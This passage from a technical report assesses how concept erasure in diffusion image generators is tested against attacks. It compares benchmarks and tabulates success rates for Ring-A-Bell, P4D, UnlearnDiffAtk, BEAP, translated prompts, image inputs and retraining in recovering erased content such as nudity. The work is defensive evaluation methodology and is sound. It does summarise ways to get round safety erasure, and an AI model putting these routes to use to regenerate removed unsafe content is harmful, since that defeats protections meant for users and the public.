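The base-model rate is what the attack would have scored if erasure had done nothing. Moon and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell prompts for ten art styles on the base model and on erased models. The prompts produced the style in 33.9% of the base model's images and 20.6% of the images after erasure with UCE. About three-fifths of the attack's effect therefore survived UCE, although 20.6% sounds fairly low on its own. After erasure with ESD, the rate was 4.7%.

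Some attacks prepare a new input for each model, so the tester has to repeat the whole procedure on the base model to get a baseline. *VisualErase* does this for TINA+ on Van Gogh's style, a baseline that the papers on TINA and TINA+ don't report. The attack succeeds 76% of the time on the unerased model, 68% on AdvUnlearn and 60% on ESD, so erasure reduced its success by only 8 points with AdvUnlearn and 16 with ESD.

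Testing an attack on the unerased base model can also show that the attack is faulty. For nudity, *VisualErase* reports that Concept Inversion succeeds in 46.5% of cases on ESD but 3.5% on the base model, under the stricter judge. The base model should be easier to attack, and Miksa and colleagues measured a 94.73% success rate for this attack on the same model, using their own prompts and judge. The attack probably ran badly on the base model in *VisualErase*. It may also have run badly on some of the erased models, where a low success rate would look like good erasure.

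## What published evaluations cover and what they leave unmeasured

Even with a sound judge and a clear budget, a success rate describes only the attacks that were run. The table below compares eight evaluations by the attacker each one tests. Four are benchmarks that run the same tests on many erasure methods: the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark of Moon and colleagues, M-ErasureBench, the Robust Unlearning Benchmark (*RUB*) of Xuan and Li (2025), and the *eval-unlearn* software library of Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026). Two are papers that propose a defence: the TEA paper by Farashah and colleagues (2026), and *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, in which Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) introduce TRuST. The other two are the attack papers on BEAP and RECALL, included for contrast. These eight are only a sample, so the number of rows with a given gap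 doesn't show how common that gap is in the literature.

| Evaluation | Access | Knowledge of the defence | Inputs attacked | Budget stated | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, Moon and colleagues | A CLIP text encoder | None used | Prompts | 1,000 attack prompts per concept | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| RUB, Xuan and Li | Weights of the erased and the base model | None used | Prompts | At most 100 search steps per prompt | Not named |
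| M-ErasureBench, Weng and colleagues | Weights, or a surrogate | None used | Prompts, learned embeddings, starting latents | 1,500 steps per embedding | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| eval-unlearn, Mansi and colleagues | Weights for P4D, a text encoder for the rest | None used | Prompts | Saved with each run, not in the paper | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| TRuST, Mansi and colleagues | Prompt lists; weights for P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk | Full knowledge assumed, none used | Prompts; weights in two extra tests | 30 steps for retraining, none in the main text for prompt searches | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
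| TEA, Farashah and colleagues | Prompt lists; weights for "white-box" tests | None described | Prompts | None for the white-box searches | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, FLUX.1-dev |
| BEAP, Komaei Koma and colleagues | Queries | Only what the images reveal | Prompts | 100 images per prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| RECALL, Liu and colleagues | Weights | None used | A picture with a fixed prompt | 50 noise levels per prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |

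None of the eight designed an attack around a particular defence. Five attack only through prompts, and TRuST uses only prompts and changes to the weights. Learned embeddings are more common in defence papers than the table suggests. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tests a learned-embedding attack, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell, the same three attacks that Miksa and colleagues used.

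The software can also limit which attacks are tested. eval-unlearn passes batches of prompts to every erasure method through an interface, so an attack that supplies an image or a latent would need an extension. The library can also save optimised prompts to disk to avoid repeating the search. If someone tests one model with P4D prompts found on another, the test replays those prompts without running a white-box search on the model being tested.

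### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

Moon and colleagues test seven erasure methods on 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten art styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Pikachu, and three kinds of unsafe content. Each concept has 16,000 prompts. A language model wrote 10,000 of them as ordinary requests, 5,000 are translations into five languages, and 1,000 come from Ring-A-Bell. The benchmark's "attack robustness" test consists entirely of the Ring-A-Bell prompts. Each figure is the share of images in which the judge found the concept. AC is Ablating Concepts, and SA is Selective Amnesia, a fine-tuning method that took more than 476 processor hours per model.

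| Model | Styles, plain | Styles, Ring-A-Bell | Characters and other IP, plain | The same, Ring-A-Bell | Unsafe content, plain | Unsafe content, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.8% | 33.9% | 68.3% | 39.3% | 64.7% | 79.6% |
| SLD | 21.3% | 10.6% | 34.9% | 16.4% | 33.9% | 50.6% |
| AC | 41.3% | 23.1% | 33.0% | 25.5% | 43.8% | 58.8% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 34.3% | 47.6% |
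| UCE | 36.3% | 20.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| SA | 19.9% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 8.2% | 32.7% | 44.7% |
| Receler | 3.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27.2% | 38.9% |
| MACE | 19.6% | 9.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 34.4% | 36.0% |

For styles and intellectual property, Ring-A-Bell succeeded less often than plain prompts on every model in the table. An attacker would use the plain prompts instead, so these robustness scores understate how often an attacker would succeed. For unsafe content, the attack succeeded more often than plain prompts, but it did so on the base model too. ESD produces unsafe content at 53% of the base model's rate on plain prompts and 60% on attack prompts, so Ring-A-Bell seems mostly to have produced stronger requests and undone only a little of the erasure.

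Moon and colleagues write that a prompt-optimisation attack can check unlearning at the level of the model's parameters. Ring-A-Bell can't do that here because its search uses only a text encoder, not the erased model.

Translated prompts are a more revealing attack in some cases, although the benchmark lists them under a separate heading. After AC erased celebrities, they still appeared in 2.2% of images from English prompts, 4.6% from Ring-A-Bell prompts and 12.8% from translated prompts. With MACE, translated requests for unsafe content succeeded 35.4% of the time, slightly more often than on the base model (32.2%). Anyone who speaks Spanish or has a translation program can run this attack.

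### The Robust Unlearning Benchmark

RUB covers 15 unlearning methods across image classification, filling in masked pictures, and text-to-image generation. For text-to-image generation, Xuan and Li run UnlearnDiffAtk against seven methods, with up to 100 search steps per prompt. They use the erased models and prompts that Zhang and colleagues published with the attack. Each table cell gives the success rate before and after the attack. FMN stands for Forget-Me-Not, and EraseDiff, SalUn and ScissorHands are other fine-tuning methods.

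| Method | Church | Garbage truck | Parachute | Tench | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0% → 8% | 0% → 6% | 2% → 14% | 0% → 6% | 7.6% → 35.6% |
| ScissorHands | 0% → 8% | 0% → 4% | 2% → 44% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 11.9% |
| EraseDiff | 6% → 76% | 6% → 52% | 4% → 82% | 0% → 12% | 0% → 5.9% |
| SalUn | 10% → 68% | 2% → 50% | 8% → 88% | 0% → 24% | 1.7% → 24.6% |
| ESD | 14% → 76% | 2% → 44% | 6% → 80% | 0% → 46% | 21.2% → 90.7% |
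| SPM | 44% → 96% | 4% → 82% | 26% → 96% | 6% → 94% | 55.9% → 100% |
| FMN | 52% → 96% | 46% → 98% | 52% → 100% | 36% → 100% | 88.1% → 100% |

No method does best on every concept. EraseDiff produces parachutes on 82% of prompts and nudity on 5.9%, while the rates for AdvUnlearn are 14% and 35.6%. If a benchmark tested only one of these concepts, the ranking of the two methods would depend on which one it tested.

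The ESD row also suggests that attacks succeed more often when they are allowed more steps. Zhang and colleagues stopped after 40 steps and measured success rates of 60% for churches, 54% for parachutes, 36% for tench and 24% for garbage trucks. With up to 100 steps, the rates are 10 to 26 points higher. Other settings may differ too, but the plain-prompt rates in the two studies are within two points of each other.

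A search limited to 100 steps may still miss attacks that a longer one would find. Xuan and Li report the average number of steps per prompt, apparently counting each failure as 100. For garbage trucks erased with ScissorHands, the average is 99.7. If there were 50 prompts, as in the original study, the two successful searches averaged about 92 steps, close to the limit.

Xuan and Li say they assume a worst-case white-box attacker to evaluate the "upper bound" of what an attacker can recover. Their definition of robust unlearning requires that no input bring the content back. But their experiment runs only one search over prompts, so its result is a lower bound. They in effect concede this in their appendix, where they note that the search doesn't explore every possible input. They also give the attacker the base model, which UnlearnDiffAtk never uses.

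RUB attacks image inputs only in the task of filling in masked pictures, where the model takes no prompt. After one unlearning method, changing the masked picture by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 restored most of the reconstruction quality. This suggests that small image changes can matter, but the experiment did not test a generator that receives a prompt and a picture together.

The classification task includes a control that research on image generators lacks, a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data. When the task was to forget a whole class of pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection, the attack never made the retrained classifier recognise that class, but it raised recognition from 0% to 98.3% in a model unlearned with a sparsity method. When the task was to forget individual pictures, the retrained classifier labelled 93.8% of them correctly without the attack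 and 99.98% with it. This classifier had never seen the pictures, so it must have recognised them from what it learned about similar ones, though Xuan and Li interpret the result as insufficient robustness. Without the retrained model for comparison, a tester could mistake a similar score from an unlearned model for leftover memory.

### The same label on different tests

Mansi and colleagues test TRuST, which fine-tunes only the cross-attention parameters that most affect a concept and reselects them after every step. They divide attackers into static ones and adaptive ones, who have full knowledge of the erased model and the procedure that produced it, and they use P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk as the adaptive attacks. This report classes both as static white-box attacks, because they compute gradients through the erased model but use no information about TRuST, and the same procedures are run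 against every other method in the comparison.

An adaptive attack on TRuST would be based on how the method works. In the TRuST paper, switching off the 14 parameters identified for "dog" left the model able to draw dogs. Mansi and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the network, so they use fine-tuning. An attacker could therefore test whether the fine-tuned model still draws dogs when the request reaches the denoiser through a learned embedding or a latent. The paper tests neither.

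Farashah and colleagues use the labels differently:

| Test | In the TRuST paper | In the TEA paper |
|---|---|---|
| P4D | Adaptive | Black-box |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Adaptive | White-box |
| Ring-A-Bell | Static | Black-box and white-box |
| MMA-Diffusion | Static | Black-box and white-box |
| I2P | A black-box attack that paraphrases the concept | Real user prompts, not designed as attacks |

For the black-box tests, Farashah and colleagues replay existing lists of prompts from Ring-A-Bell, P4D and MMA-Diffusion. Finding the P4D prompts took a white-box search, but replaying them requires no white-box access. For the white-box tests, they run UnlearnDiffAtk and "white-box variants" of the other two, but don't explain how the variants differ from the originals. A variant of Ring-A-Bell could search with the erased model's own text encoder, or it could use the two-model version that Ring-A-Bell's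 inventors derived but chose not to run. The difference matters for TEA, which alters only the text encoder. A search with the altered encoder would use everything the erasure changed, while a search with the public encoder would use none of it.

These are the P4D success rates for nudity in both papers:

| Model | TRuST paper, "adaptive" | TEA paper, "black-box" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.9% | 86.4% |
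| ESD | 75.0% | 26.1% |
| UCE | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| SAFREE | 38.4% | 48.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.0% | 1.1% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 5.2% |

A search run against each model should succeed more often than a replayed list of prompts, and it does for ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn. For SAFREE and SalUn, the replayed list succeeds more often. SAFREE may have made the gradients less useful to the search, as Chin and colleagues found with other sampling-time methods. The papers also use different judge settings and slightly different base models, which may contribute to the discrepancy. AdvUnlearn resists "P4D" better than SalUn in one paper and far worse in the other.

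Reported attack success rates can differ even when the attack, defence and concept have the same names. For UnlearnDiffAtk against AdvUnlearn on nudity, Miksa and colleagues report 3.4%, the TRuST paper 21.1%, *VisualErase* 23.2% with NudeNet as the judge, and RUB 35.6%. Results also vary within the TRuST paper, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against the more robust version of TRuST in 1.2% of attempts in the main comparison but in 3.9% to 4.9% in a later test of numerical precision.

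### Models newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), the paper that introduced AdvUnlearn, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 by default. As of September 2026, eval-unlearn still targets that version and leaves Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL to future work.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are *flow-matching* models. Their network predicts a velocity $v_\theta$ instead of noise, and the sampler follows

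$$\frac{dz}{dt}=v_\theta(z,t,c)$$

from noise to a picture. Their text input also differs. Version 3.5 has three text encoders, two from the CLIP family and a larger language model called T5. FLUX has one CLIP encoder, which supplies a single summary of the prompt, and T5, which supplies the codes for the individual tokens. An attack that optimises a prompt only on a CLIP encoder therefore reaches only part of what these models read.

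Farashah and colleagues tested TEA and two rivals on version 3.5. DES also retrains text encoders, and SAFREE acts at sampling time. The figures are average success rates over the three replayed prompt lists:

| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.6% | 42.8% |
| SAFREE | 55.6% | 25.1% |
| DES | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| TEA | 1.1% | 7.5% |

The prompts work less than half as well on the unerased version 3.5, so low rates there are weaker evidence that a method works. DES leaves about 1% of the base model's rate on version 1.4 and 58% on version 3.5, where it is no better than SAFREE. TEA leaves about 1% and 18%, respectively. These shares are only a rough comparison because the percentages imply that two of the three lists contained different prompts for the two models (107 and 272 prompts for version 1.4, 79 and 121 for version 3.5). Even so, the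 DES result on version 3.5 could not have been predicted from its result on version 1.4.

For FLUX, Farashah and colleagues loaded two text encoders they had already altered for version 3.5, without any further training, and the average success rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. With LlavaGuard, the stricter judge, the rate after erasure was below 1% on two of the lists but 16.5% on Ring-A-Bell, compared with 46.8% for the unerased model. An attacker with the released weights could put the public encoders back just as easily, but the paper excludes attackers who change the weights.

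The attack results for TEA on flow-matching models all come from replayed prompts. Tae and colleagues add retraining on FLUX. In principle, a tester can also invert a picture on such a model by following the velocity backwards, and attacks that use learned embeddings or uploaded pictures should work too. The evaluations in the table above report none of these three attacks on flow-matching models.

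### What each missing test leaves unknown

A missing test doesn't make a model weak, but other studies give an idea of how large the surprise could be.

| Missing test | What stays unknown | What happened where somebody ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box search | Whether an outsider finds prompts that the white-box search missed | Nudity, average of five methods: 56.2% with UnlearnDiffAtk, 97.8% with BEAP |
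| Adaptive attack | Whether knowing how the defence works reveals a way round it | No example in the table above |
| Image input | Whether the model draws or passes on the concept when no words ask for it | Parachutes, average of ten methods: 19.0% with the prompt alone, 83.2% with a picture alone, much of it probably copied |
| Combined prompt and image | Whether the two inputs achieve together what neither does alone | Parachutes erased with ESD: 4% with the prompt, 20% with the picture, 94% with both |
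| Newer base model | Whether the result survives a change of architecture | DES: 1% of the base rate left on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 58% on version 3.5 |

For parachutes erased with ESD, neither the prompt-only nor the image-only result indicates how well the two attacks work when combined. A combined test therefore needs its own column in the results table.

### Matching the tests to a deployment

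The way a company offers its model determines what an attacker can submit, and therefore which tests the company can't skip.

| Deployment | Required | Useful as an audit | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | Plain, translated and published prompts; a search by queries with a language model | White-box prompt search; learned embeddings | A limit on how often these typed attacks succeed within the query budget |
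| Service that accepts images | The same, plus a picture alone, a picture with the prompt, a prompt that omits the name, and pictures prepared on a surrogate | Pictures prepared on the erased weights; latent inversion with controls | The same for typed and uploaded inputs, for the kinds of picture tested |
| Released weights | All of these, plus learned embeddings, supplied latents, retraining at several budgets, and replacement of altered parts | Controls on a model that never learned the concept | That the listed attacks failed at the listed cost |

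For a text-only service, the tester should run the required attacks through the complete service, including its filters, and repeat them on the bare model. Otherwise a later change to a filter could expose a weakness that nobody had measured. If a white-box search finds an ordinary prompt that succeeds, that also counts as a failure, because a customer could type it. A successful learned embedding is only a warning, since customers can't enter embeddings.

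Suppose a company has erased lighthouses from an image generator and tries a language-model search on 300 independent requests, with up to 100 images for each. If no lighthouse appears, the company can be 95% confident that this search succeeds on fewer than about 1% of such requests. The result doesn't establish the same limit for searches the company didn't run, or show that the concept is gone from the model.

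A service that accepts images also has to test unaltered pictures, since uploading one takes no skill. An output that copies a lighthouse from an uploaded picture counts as a failure here, but the company should report these cases separately because checking uploads may be enough to stop them. If the service inverts uploaded pictures before editing them, latent inversion becomes a required test instead of an audit test.

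With released weights, the attacker chooses the inputs, the sampler and the software, so defences that act at sampling time should not count. Tests of retraining need several training budgets. Mansi and colleagues fine-tuned a TRuST model for 30 steps on 349 explicit pictures, and the share of unsafe images on I2P prompts rose only from 0.27% to 0.38%. They also ran the model at three numerical precisions and found little change. Both tests are rare in this literature and worth copying, but the fine-tuning test covers only one training budget. Running the same 30 steps on a model with weaker erasure would have shown whether the procedure can restore erased content at all.

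### Full coverage or a small set

Running every attack on every unlearning method and concept would take a lot of computing time. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark has 231 combinations of method and concept. Zhang and colleagues needed about 31 minutes per prompt to run UnlearnDiffAtk, so running it on 50 prompts for each combination would take roughly 6,000 hours. BEAP needed 32 images per prompt on average. At the two seconds per image that Mansi and colleagues report for an A100 processor, generating the images for the same prompts would take about 200 hours, plus the time to run the language model. Retraining with the method of Tae and colleagues takes 2.4 minutes per concept, or about 9 hours for all 231 combinations, not including the time to generate the test images.

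Benchmarks could free up some of the images needed for better coverage by using fewer plain prompts. The sampling error is at most about one percentage point in either direction with 10,000 plain prompts per concept, and would be about three with 1,000. The 9,000 images saved would be enough to run BEAP on about 280 prompts. For most purposes that is a worthwhile trade, because BEAP has changed success rates by tens of points.

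A small set of attacks should cover different kinds of input before it includes a second attack of the same kind. Three prompt attacks, as in eval-unlearn, can give the same result and all miss what a learned embedding would find. A reasonable core is plain and translated prompts, one query-based search by a language model, one learned embedding, and one picture tested both alone and with the prompt. If the company will release the weights, the set should also include retraining. These tests don't cover adaptive attacks, which can't be standardised, so the tester should also set aside a few days for someone to read how the defence works and try to get round it.

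Full coverage matters because exceptions are common. REFORGE failed against MACE on most parachutes, but RECALL succeeded, and BARRIER did worse against a prompt search than against a learned embedding. Any fixed set of attacks will therefore miss the strongest one against some model. Starting with the tests that need the least computation reduces the problem. One clear success refutes a claim of robustness, so the tester can stop there and run the most demanding searches only on models that have passed everything else.

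A public set of attacks also becomes a weaker test as developers train against it. Benchmarks need a public set so that results stay comparable, but for a release decision the tester can keep the same kinds of attack and change the wordings, the reference pictures and the language model.
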